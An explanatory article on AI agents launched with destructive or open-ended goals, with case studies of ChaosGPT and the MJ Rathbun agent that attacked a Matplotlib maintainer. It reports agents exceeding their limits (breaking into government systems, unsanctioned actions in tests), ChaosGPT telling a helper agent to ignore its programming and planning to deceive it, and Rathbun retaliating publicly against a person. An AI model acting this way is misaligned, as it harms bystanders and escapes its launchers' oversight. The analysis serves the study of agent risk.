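# AI agents deliberately launched with destructive or open-ended goals

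## How a person sets an AI agent loose

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out a series of actions toward a goal. The person who starts the agent and sets its goal is its launcher. Launchers usually state the goal in a sentence or two of ordinary language. They may then approve every action, check on the agent occasionally, or leave it unattended. Most want help with code or email, but a few have given an agent a destructive goal, or one with no endpoint, and left it running. ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity, made the practice famous in spring 2023.

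Agents have since become much more capable and much more common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links OpenClaw, software for running agents that became popular in 2026, to security and alignment concerns. It also lists acute misuse, crises of accountability, and loss of control as worries about powerful agents. An agent that somebody deliberately sets loose can involve both misuse and loss of control, though the first is usually attributed to malicious people and the second to misbehaving machines.

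### From chat model to agent

A language model takes in text and predicts what should come next, one chunk at a time. When the model is used as a chatbot, a person reads the reply and decides what to do about it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) distinguishes between a model, which answers a query with text in one pass, and an agent, which works through a task by gathering what it needs, choosing a step, taking it and adjusting to the result.

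The model can be the same in both cases. The difference is the software around it, called the agent program. This program sends the model the goal, a list of tools (a web browser, a command line, perhaps an email account or a payment card) and a record of everything so far. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool in a format the program can read. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back. The record now shows, for example, that a page failed to load or a payment went through. The model uses this information to propose the next step, and the cycle repeats.

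Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, and adds that many such designs take only a few lines of code. It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer fixed the order of steps in advance. The distinction matters a good deal when something goes wrong, because no one wrote down the agent's steps before it ran.

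The program also supplies memory, since a model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Memory can be as simple as a running transcript, or it can be a database that the agent reads and writes over many sessions, so it can resume a plan days after making it.

A person has to do very little to launch an agent. Auto-GPT, an agent program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, prompted its user for a name, a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals. It then broke the objective into smaller tasks and worked through them using OpenAI's models, which the user paid for.

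A program can ask a person for approval before carrying out a model's request to use a tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default for every action, and people tired of it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had probably moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong.

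By August 2026, Anthropic had replaced permission prompts with an automated check as the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one planted, clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them caught it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's own figures, for a feature that makes its product more convenient. Still, it is easy to believe that the check catches more than people do, since only about 5% of testers who had already clicked through 50 or more prompts caught the command.

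Running an agent without approving each step is now common. Claude Code users chose a mode with no checks in a quarter of interactive sessions. The choice is therefore weak evidence of a launcher's motives. An approval step mainly protects the launcher from the agent's mistakes, and a launcher who wants to cause damage can approve every step or choose a mode with no checks.

### Goals with an end and goals without one

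Suppose a woman tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday morning for under 200 euros. The agent compares fares, fills in the form, pays, and receives a confirmation number. It has met the goal, so the program leaves the loop. If no such fare exists, the agent reports that, and the run also ends.

Now she tells it to keep increasing her savings. The first week looks much like the flight. The agent finds an account with better interest and cancels a subscription that nobody uses. Then it carries on, because no balance counts as enough. Once the easy steps run out, only steps she would have wanted to hear about first remain, such as dropping the home insurance, selling the car, or borrowing money to trade with. These are all consistent with her instruction, and she didn't rule them out because she was thinking about interest rates.

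An open-ended goal is a goal with no stated point at which the agent is finished and should stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's loop as repeating until the agent achieves its goal or exhausts a budget. The flight can end either way. The savings goal leaves only the budget, unless a person steps in, which is why builders of agents commonly add a hard limit such as a maximum number of rounds. (Anthropic's guide uses "open-ended" more loosely, for any problem whose number of steps nobody can predict. A stubborn software bug fits that description and still has an end.)

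Whether a goal is open-ended is separate from whether it is harmful. "Wipe this server" is destructive, but the task ends when the disk is empty. A goal with no end point gives the agent many more chances to choose a method that nobody discussed. In practice, people give agents both bounded and open-ended tasks. Anthropic had Claude rate agent actions from 1 to 10 by how independently the agent seemed to be operating. Restaurant reservations scored around 3 to 4, and cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

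### The people involved

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, separates the parties whose choices shape what an agent does. The developer trains the underlying model, which broadly sets what the model can do and which instructions it will refuse because it judges them harmful. Whoever writes the agent program writes the loop, connects the tools and decides whether there is an approval step. The white paper assigns this work to a "system deployer", who also operates the finished system, but someone who downloads an agent program and runs it on a laptop at home becomes its operator. The launcher is the white paper's "user", who initiates a particular agent and gives it its goal. The people the agent affects may have agreed to nothing and may not know that they are dealing with software.

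Agents can start other agents, so *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts an AI system as a possible user of another. But the launcher is always a person, the one who started the first agent in the chain.

Shavit and colleagues give an example of how responsibility for an agent's mistake can be divided. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Each of four parties could have helped prevent this, so each can blame the others. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

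Everyone in that story would have preferred no ticket. A launcher who wants the damage no longer acts as the safeguard closest to the agent. The developer also has less influence if the launcher uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The only people left to intervene are the agent program's author, who may have published the code for free and have no idea who is running it, and the people the agent affects.

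### Misuse, misalignment, recall and loss of control

Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. The woman whose agent sells her car has not misused the agent, because she intended no harm.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or chooses means, that a particular person or organisation did not intend, so the term is useful only if one specifies whose intent counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lets the reference point vary with the context, which may be the intent of developers, users, particular communities, or society as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the developer's intent alone. Whether an agent that helps a burglar counts as misaligned depends on this choice, because the agent does what its launcher intends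 but very likely what its developer tried to prevent.

Making a model follow its user more faithfully can make it easier to misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

Recall is the launcher's practical ability to stop the agent and every copy of it. A launcher who has lost the password to the rented server, or who is asleep while the agent works, lacks this ability even if a stop button exists. Stopping one process also achieves little if the same agent is running on another machine. Recall doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending emails.

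The person who launched an agent can lose the ability to recall it while someone else can still intervene. The developer may cut off access to the model, or a hosting company may shut down the server. In the worse case, called loss of control, nobody can recall or correct an agent that is still acting.

Definitions of loss of control often differ on whether the term implies that people cannot get control back, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is less strict and covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the Institute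 for Security and Technology's definition, reproduced in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), control is lost when a system departs from its authorised constraints until its operator can no longer prevent "undesired and unintended outcomes" or return it to a safe state.

That last wording only fits an operator who set constraints and wants them restored. A launcher with a destructive goal may have set none, and may be pleased with the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be good. It adds that nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether the people who hold them could direct future systems that way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through enough disruption, even if no AI system gains it.

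### Harm that nobody specified

Agents already use means that nobody requested, even when the person who launched them had an innocent goal. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* describes how an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending ran into blocks in June 2026, broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and then accessed three other government systems. The article also reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. Some of the test tasks were misconfigured, which made the intended route difficult or impossible, and some agents then looked for another.

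An agent can also choose means its launcher did not intend when the goal is destructive. In a hypothetical case, a man fired by a bakery tells an agent to hurt the business, expecting it to post a few dozen fake one-star reviews. Instead, the agent emails the bakery's payroll firm in the owner's name and closes the account, leaving eleven employees unpaid, including a friend of his. The man intended harm, but he neither chose nor foresaw this harm, and he might have called the agent off had he known. The case can be classed as misuse because of his instruction, or as an agent choosing unintended means because of the unpaid wages. Published schemes differ in how they classify such cases.

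Four questions help to pull a case like this apart, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. **What did the launcher want?** Often only the launcher knows, and a launcher whose agent has hurt someone has every reason to remember it as a joke or an experiment.
2. **What goal did the agent receive?** The exact wording counts here, in the prompt or the settings file, and it can be milder or wilder than what the launcher had in mind.
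3. **What did the agent do unprompted?** Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that oversight should rest on records the agent cannot alter, rather than on its own account of what it did.
4. **Could the launcher recall the agent, and if not, could anyone else stop it?** Whether anybody tried is a separate matter.

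## ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity

Auto-GPT came out on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4. In an early description, which a user copied into the LessWrong forum discussion *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, its author, Richards, wrote that the program "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Net worth has no upper limit, so even the advertised use gave the agent an open-ended goal. Within a week, an anonymous user had given it the goal of destroying humanity.

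### Continuous mode and the five goals

Auto-GPT normally waited for its user after proposing each action. The user could type "y" to authorise the action, add a number to authorise several in a row, or type "n" to quit, according to *Auto-GPT*, the instructions that Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, distributed with the code.

Continuous mode removed the pause. The company advised against using it, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the agent might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. Pressing Ctrl+C stopped the program. Later documentation for the project, now spelled AutoGPT, still included the mode and the warning.

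On 5 April 2023, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of about 24 minutes with the title "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". The description called the agent a modified version of Auto-GPT that used OpenAI's official API, the paid service through which outside programs send requests to OpenAI's models, as Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet phenomena, reports. The video begins with continuous mode switched on and the warning on the screen. The launcher had named the agent ChaosGPT and assigned it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Below that came five goals, each with a line of explanation. Inquirer Technology, in *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023), gives them in full. In substance they were:

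1. Destroy humanity, which the AI regards as a threat to itself and to the planet.
2. Establish global dominance by gathering as much power and as many resources as possible.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, for amusement or as an experiment.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, using social media to brainwash followers.
5. Attain immortality through continued existence, replication and evolution.

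The first goal could in principle be completed, but the fifth could not, because an agent can never finish staying in existence. The person launching the agent typed "y" and it started.

### Searches, tweets and a failed recruitment

At each step, the model wrote notes under fixed headings before choosing an action. Futurism quotes the first set. Under "thoughts", the model wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Under "reasoning", it wrote that it could then work out how to use them. The plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and design strategies for including the weapons in its long-term planning. Under "criticism", it wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents.

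The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961 that remains the most powerful weapon ever detonated. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, one of the first reports on the case, describes how the agent then chose to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes some of the reasoning in the agent's notes. According to the notes, the agent would need more power before it could have such a weapon, and manipulating people was the best way to get power, as long as it broke no laws. Either the model's training or some standing instruction in the program could have led an agent told to exterminate humanity to plan on obeying the law.

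Auto-GPT could also start a second agent, and ChaosGPT asked one running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. That failed too, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

When Vice wrote about the case, the agent's only effect on the outside world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. In one, it described the Tsar Bomba and asked what would happen "if I got my hands on one". In the other, it called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them before they could do more harm to the planet. This largely restated its instructions, since the wording is close to the explanation attached to its first goal, which described humanity as a threat to the planet's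 well-being.

The account grew quickly after news outlets covered it. On 9 April it began asking internet personalities to join its cause. By 14 April it had 9,778 followers, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to *ChaosGPT*, a post on the Scanalyst forum whose author saw the account gain another 104 while writing. Attracting followers was a step the agent had set for itself, so this growth was its one measurable success. Press coverage probably caused most of it, and there is no sign that the followers did anything for the agent beyond reading and replying.

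The Scanalyst post also links to a second recording, in which the agent answers comments on Twitter and searches Google for ways to manipulate people. A reader's reply under the post suggests that the results included guilt-tripping, lying and flattery. Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?* reproduces one of the agent's less menacing tweets, which encourages a Twitter user to keep running "CounterChaosGPT", apparently a rival, and to share any useful details.

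The first video ends with the agent no closer to obtaining a weapon. Coverage from that April includes no final action or shutdown announcement, and it leaves open whether Twitter removed the account or the launcher lost interest. One user in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wondered whether the agent was still running. Followers of its Twitter account would have had no easy way to tell, because the account could keep posting in the agent's name after the program had stopped.

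### Why nothing came of it

ChaosGPT planned to search for weapons, write an article about them and then design strategies, but the last step only restated the problem it had to solve. In the notes that journalists quoted, the agent didn't explain how it would get from reading about a bomb to possessing one. It didn't identify who holds nuclear weapons, what protects them, or what it could offer anyone in exchange. It picked the Tsar Bomba because a news article ranked it first, although the Soviet Union had detonated that bomb in 1961.

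ChaosGPT's tools were modest, though more capable than its behaviour suggests. According to Futurism, it could browse the internet, read and write files, communicate with other GPT agents and execute code. An agent that can write and run programs can in principle attack other computers, but no report describes ChaosGPT using code execution for anything of consequence. It also had no known money and no passwords to important systems. The user on OpenAI's forum made roughly this point, arguing that passwords protect most critical systems and that the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker in getting past them. That user considered ChaosGPT closer to a "troll bot".

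Memory was another weakness. The video's title advertised memory, and Auto-GPT did save information between steps, by default in a file on the user's computer. But Significant Gravitas explained in the instructions that the program wiped this memory at every start. (These instructions date from shortly after the run, so the details may have differed on 5 April.) The forum user believed that ChaosGPT's memory existed only inside its GPT-3.5 helpers and vanished when the laptop was off. That is probably wrong about where the memory was, but the effect was much the same. ChaosGPT would have had to start over whenever someone restarted the program, so it was unlikely to get far.

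Even within a single run, Auto-GPT agents often got stuck in loops. Developers blamed their poor record of what they had already done, which led them to repeat the same sub-task. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the finite context window, which limits how much text a model can take into account at once. Early mistakes also affected later steps, because the agent relied on its own output and no person corrected it. ChaosGPT's return to Google after the failed recruitment fits this pattern, but searching after a setback is also reasonable, and the published accounts give too little detail to show how often it repeated itself.

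Cost would also have limited a long run, so "forever" in practice meant until the launcher ran out of money or patience. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) of input, and the launcher paid again at every step. An agent sending 4,000 tokens a minute would have cost about $7 an hour, not counting the model's replies.

Auto-GPT had these problems with harmless goals too, and was too unreliable to achieve world domination. When the Wired journalist Will Knight asked it to find a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. Its developer, Significant Gravitas, warned users that it might perform poorly in complex business settings and asked anyone who saw it do well to share the results.

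### Which model, and which safety filters?

Reports disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5 but offers no evidence. Futurism and Outlook Business imply GPT-4, though both appear to infer this from how Richards promoted Auto-GPT. Outlook Business also wrongly attributes Auto-GPT to OpenAI, so its technical details deserve some caution.

The program's settings don't establish which model ChaosGPT used. By default, Auto-GPT used GPT-4 as its main model and GPT-3.5 for lesser jobs such as summarising files, but it also had a GPT-3.5-only mode for people without API access to GPT-4. The launcher's video description mentioned only the official API, which served both models. GPT-4 is the natural guess if the launcher used the standard settings, but The Decoder may well be right, and the published evidence can't rule out either model.

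Which main model ChaosGPT used affects how much anyone can learn from its failure. If it was GPT-3.5, ChaosGPT did not test the best model available at the time. The agent planning humanity's destruction and the agent that declined to help would also have been running on the same model.

Sources also disagree about whether ChaosGPT involved bypassing safety measures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses ChaosGPT in its chapter on malicious use and says that an open-source project "bypassed the AI's safety filters", which suggests that someone defeated a protection. Contemporary reports don't describe a bypass. They say that the launcher answered Auto-GPT's usual opening questions and the model carried on without refusing.

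The only attempted bypass came from the agent itself, when ChaosGPT told its GPT-3.5 helper to ignore its programming. The helper still didn't cooperate. A commenter on LessWrong described the episode as an attempt to start ChatGPT instances "with bypassed content filters". Hendrycks and colleagues don't say what they based their claim on, but it may come from a similar retelling.

Their wording is easier to defend if read loosely. Telling a model to play a villain is a familiar way to get text it would otherwise refuse to write, and ChaosGPT's assigned character may have had that effect whether or not the launcher planned it. The launcher also said the program was modified and, as far as the coverage shows, never published the changes, so a deliberate bypass remains possible, though the simpler explanation is that the model didn't refuse.

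The model may not have refused because it judged each step separately. Searching for the most destructive weapon in history and writing an article on the results are ordinary research tasks, so it would have found little to decline before the tweets about eliminating humanity. The helper received its question about deadly weapons in a new conversation, probably without the character and the five goals. That would explain the different responses, although no one has published the full prompts.

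### What the launcher did and wanted

The Scanalyst post claims that a human defined only the agent's name, description and goals, and that the AI ran autonomously for the rest of the session. That may be accurate for the text on the screen, but it leaves out that somebody installed and modified the program, paid OpenAI, switched on continuous mode, recorded the session, and uploaded it to YouTube.

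The launcher almost certainly opened the Twitter account, too. None of the reports describes the agent signing up for one, and the tools that Futurism lists include none designed for creating accounts or posting tweets. The launcher may have added a posting tool, which would explain the word "modified", or may have copied the agent's text into Twitter by hand. Vice and others write that the agent sent the tweets, and perhaps it did. Either way, the agent could reach the public only because a person had set up a way for it to do so.

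The launcher's motive is harder to establish. The launcher never came forward in the coverage, and Outlook Business found that little was known about them. Inquirer Technology imagines a YouTuber wondering whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity. The Decoder calls the experiment macabre or entertaining, depending on one's point of view. Vice's reporter disagreed with a user who posted the video to Auto-GPT's chat server with the comment "This is not funny".

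Others saw ChaosGPT as a useful warning. One LessWrong commenter thought the stunt might be "exactly the best move right now", because the model was still too weak to succeed and the public could see how easily anyone could make an agent try. That doesn't establish that whoever launched it intended it as a warning.

Entertainment seems the most likely motive for launching ChaosGPT, perhaps with some intent to warn. Someone seriously attempting mass murder would be unlikely to announce it on YouTube with a title, a narrated character and a link to a Twitter feed. The theatrical goals, including the pleasure the AI was supposed to take in chaos, also look more like a script for a film villain than a plan for an attack. However, this judgement about an anonymous person rests on one video and some tweets. Futurism found the launcher's motives more worrying than anything the agent accomplished,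 which assumes that the launcher meant at least some of it.

The agent's own notes don't show whether it had motives. Inquirer Technology argues that ChaosGPT had no motives or intentions and was following its user's commands, much as a child told to clean a room works out that this includes putting away the toys. Whatever one thinks about machine intentions in general, the point about commands is sound here, because the hostility came from the user who launched the agent, and the model responded with searches, tweets and a plan to deceive its helper.

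Because of that division, we can't tell from the instruction alone whether ChaosGPT was misuse. If the launcher was joking, nobody intended the harm that the goals described. But the agent would have received the same five goals from someone who meant them, and a more capable agent might have pursued them just as literally in either case.

### A failure that has dated

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter cited Auto-GPT and the ChaosGPT video as reasons to worry less about GPT-4 and its successors, since the program had been out for weeks and little had come of it. This was correct, and it held up for GPT-4, but it was much weaker evidence about the successors. Developers were already trying to fix every cause of the failure for ordinary customers, because people who want an agent to run a business also want it to plan well, remember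 what it has done and stop going in circles.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed ChaosGPT's failure to its lack of "both the intelligence and the means" to operate dangerous weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues called it "merely a warning" because it couldn't form successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The break-in at the Australian Medicare statistics site showed that some agents can now hack computers. ChaosGPT provides no evidence on whether an agent can survive and spread against opposition, since no report describes it trying to copy itself, even though its fifth goal mentioned replication.

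A participant in the first LessWrong discussion quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad that people were building such agents early. He argued that if making a dangerous agent was going to be this easy, it was better for things to go wrong while the damage would be relatively contained. His argument depends on people using the early failures to prepare, and on their being able to stop the early agents. ChaosGPT could be stopped, since its launcher could press Ctrl+C and OpenAI could close the account used to access the model.

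Another participant in that discussion saw how much depended on OpenAI's ability to cut off the agent's access. An agent that uses a model through OpenAI's API stops working if OpenAI cuts it off, no matter how many copies of the agent program are running. The commenter worried about an agent built on an open-source language model, which no single company could shut down. Someone could have run such a model at home with the same five goals and chosen not to stop it with Ctrl+C.

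## MJ Rathbun, a hobbyist's coding agent that attacked a stranger

ChaosGPT was told to destroy humanity but harmed no one. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun did harm someone, though its assigned goal was benign. The person who launched it, who remains anonymous, had asked it to find and fix bugs in free scientific software. When a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh turned down one of its fixes, the agent looked into his background and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

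Most of the evidence comes from Shambaugh, the agent's blog and the launcher, and none of them is a neutral witness.

### A character file that the agent can edit

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives an agent a lasting identity and wakes it on a schedule, so it can work without anyone typing to it. The identity comes from a text file called SOUL.md. Shambaugh's series of blog posts about the case, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the default version, which includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and "This file is yours to evolve."

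The model reads the file at the start of each session and takes on the character described there. Both the launcher and the agent can edit it, and edits carry over to later sessions. For example, an agent that quarrels with a rude reviewer on Monday might add a line about not letting people push it around. On Tuesday it would read that line as a description of itself, perhaps with no record of the quarrel, and any further edits would build on it. Rathbun's copy included an instruction to tell the user about changes, but nothing forced the agent to wait for approval.

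The launcher later described the rest of the set-up in a statement that Shambaugh summarises and quotes. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the launcher's personal data. The launcher switched between models from several providers so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in science-related projects and submit the fixes. This goal was open-ended, since scientific software will probably always have more bugs to fix. The agent was also supposed to set its own reminders for nearly everything and blog often about its work, so the launcher could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

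### The rejected code and the post

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. One of them, Shambaugh, had noticed that swapping one function for another might make the library slightly faster. He wrote this up as a "good first issue", a small job that maintainers reserve for newcomers. He spent longer on the write-up than the change would have taken because he wanted somebody to learn from it.

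Rathbun submitted the change as a pull request, a proposed edit that maintainers can merge or close. It had found three places where the swap was safe and measured a 36% cut in running time. Shambaugh closed the request without a technical review because the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and he thought teaching an agent would be wasted effort. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so the code would have been rejected on technical grounds anyway.

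The agent published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" some 30 to 40 minutes after the closure, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. According to MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's own log of the episode, it had first searched GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code, for Shambaugh's earlier contributions. It found that he had made several performance fixes of the same kind, one of them with a 25% speed-up, and presented this as hypocrisy. After publishing the post, it linked to it in a comment under the closed request, then reposted the comment because the first link was wrong.

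Under the heading "Counterattack", the log describes writing, publishing and linking the post. Its list of lessons includes "Research is weaponizable". Its next steps include watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

It apologised instead. Particle News' *Matplotlib maintainers rebuff AI agent, lock discussion after bot's public attack* reports that the apology acknowledged a breach of the project's code of conduct, and that nobody could tell whether the agent or a person was behind it. It also says the accusatory post later came down, but Shambaugh, who followed the case more closely, says the post stayed up after the apology.

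About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly from readers who had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the article. Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and had time to publish a rebuttal the same day.

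The agent ran for six more days, submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. Then the launcher posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, calling the project "a kind of social experiment" and denying any part in the attack. The launcher didn't explain why the agent had been left running for those six days. A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that the statement apologized only if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh. Shambaugh asked the launcher to shut the agent down, and it soon became inactive on GitHub.

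### What the launcher wrote to it

The launcher says they supervised the agent with replies five to ten words long. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its work, the launcher usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the negative reaction to its post, the launcher told it "you should act more professional", and claims to have said nothing else about the matter.

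One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentences before and after it are denials, so the launcher almost certainly left out a "not".

The launcher also published the agent's SOUL.md file. Several lines could have pushed the agent towards a public fight:

- "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!"
- "**Don't stand down.**" The text below it told the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and to push back when necessary.
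- "**Champion Free Speech.**" This came with an instruction to always support the "USA 1st ammendment".
- "**Call things out.**"

An agent with this character could easily read a closed pull request as bullying. But the file also contained "The Only Real Rule", which began "Don't be an asshole", and elsewhere it recommended charm over cruelty. The agent broke that rule in its ordinary sense. Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, considers the configuration "very tame", and it does lack the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's refusals. Running the same file many times with the same model would show how often it produces an attack, but the launcher's habit of switching models makes that test hard to set up.

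### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that it wrote and published the post without the launcher instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives a 20% chance that the launcher ordered the attack, or watched it happen and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an AI wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it by hand. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target, but he lists evidence for all three scenarios.

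The activity record is the strongest evidence against the theory that a human was posing as the agent. With help from a reader, Shambaugh collected the account's public actions on GitHub and found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The post appeared 8 hours into this period, which also included the code submission and the apology. A person could not have kept this up for 59 hours, so software must have been doing most of the work.

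Shambaugh also cites how quickly the long posts appeared and their many signs of AI-written text, such as bold type, short lead-in questions and invented facts. This evidence is weaker, because a person using a chatbot could research a stranger and produce 1,100 words in half an hour, and the text would look the same.

The record is much less useful for telling whether the agent acted autonomously or was directed. Shambaugh concedes that the launcher could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours, and a single line telling the agent to write about him would leave no trace on GitHub. Before the launcher came forward, he had the same activity data and wrote that it was "still unclear" whether anyone had directed the post. His 75% estimate therefore seems to depend a good deal on the launcher's statement and the SOUL.md file.

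Both came from the launcher, who had reason to play down their part. Shambaugh notes that the file matches a copy in one of the agent's posts, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the launcher could also publish on that blog, so the two copies are not independent. In a comment, the agent said that guidance about not wasting effort on arguments came only after the Matplotlib incident. Shambaugh advises against relying on this comment, which also implies that the agent deployed itself.

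Some of the remaining evidence for autonomy has another possible explanation. The post stayed up after the apology, which Shambaugh takes as a sign that the launcher was absent. But the launcher says they were around to comment on the backlash, so they may simply have left it up. Shambaugh also argues that a troll would have kept attacking people, but the reaction might equally have frightened a troll off. The launcher's statement is more credible because it is unflattering. Someone inventing an excuse would probably not volunteer "you respond, dont ask me", although the admission is less damaging when made anonymously.

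It still seems most likely that the agent acted autonomously. This explanation fits its character file and doesn't assume a hidden message. The agent had already been told to blog often and handle its own replies, so it needed no further instructions to write the attack. A probability of 75% is reasonable if treated as a rough estimate rather than a measurement.

### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

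If the agent acted autonomously, Shambaugh sees two ways the file could have become combative. The launcher may have written it largely as published, in which case the attack resulted from negligence, or the agent may have started out milder and rewritten its own character over many sessions. He suspects a mixture of the two.

The person who launched the agent thinks its character file probably drifted over time. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, they say they can't tell when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file or changed. They had connected the agent early on to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and assume that some of the drift happened there. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) gives this idea some support. It cites findings that agents on Moltbook drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour more typical of their training data, and shift their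 content towards whatever attracts upvotes. But these findings concern what agents post, and an agent can change its posts without rewriting its character file.

Shambaugh, however, lists the misspellings "1st ammendment" and "Your a scientific programming God!" among the signs of a human author, because language models rarely make such mistakes. But the first is in the free speech entry, one of the two that the launcher couldn't account for. The agent may have added the heading and the launcher the rest, or the launcher may have forgotten writing the entry. Other lines do read like a model's prose. A dated history of the file would settle most of this. Shambaugh asked for one before the launcher came forward, but the launcher published only a single version.

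Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that no human told the agent to do it. He is probably right if he means that no one specifically ordered it to attack Shambaugh, but the evidence doesn't justify stating this as fact. Shambaugh himself estimates a 25% chance that a person directed or wrote the post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records only that the agent "allegedly" published it.

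Russell's statement is also less informative than it sounds. If the launcher wrote "Don't stand down", a human did tell the agent to push back against people and left it to choose how. By telling it to respond without asking, the launcher also gave up a chance to stop the post.

### What outsiders can see

Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), security writer Bruce Schneier's piece on the case, argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. With any agent, outsiders can see what its accounts do and when, but not the messages, standing instructions or edits behind an action. The same post can follow from a direct order, an instruction written weeks earlier, or neither.

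Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, posed the problem on a much larger scale. Agents there seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as a society with no human users taking part. But the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent.

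In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate the agents' behaviour from their owners'. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, whereas people prompt them at odd times. Li therefore measured how irregular each author's posting was, using the coefficient of variation:

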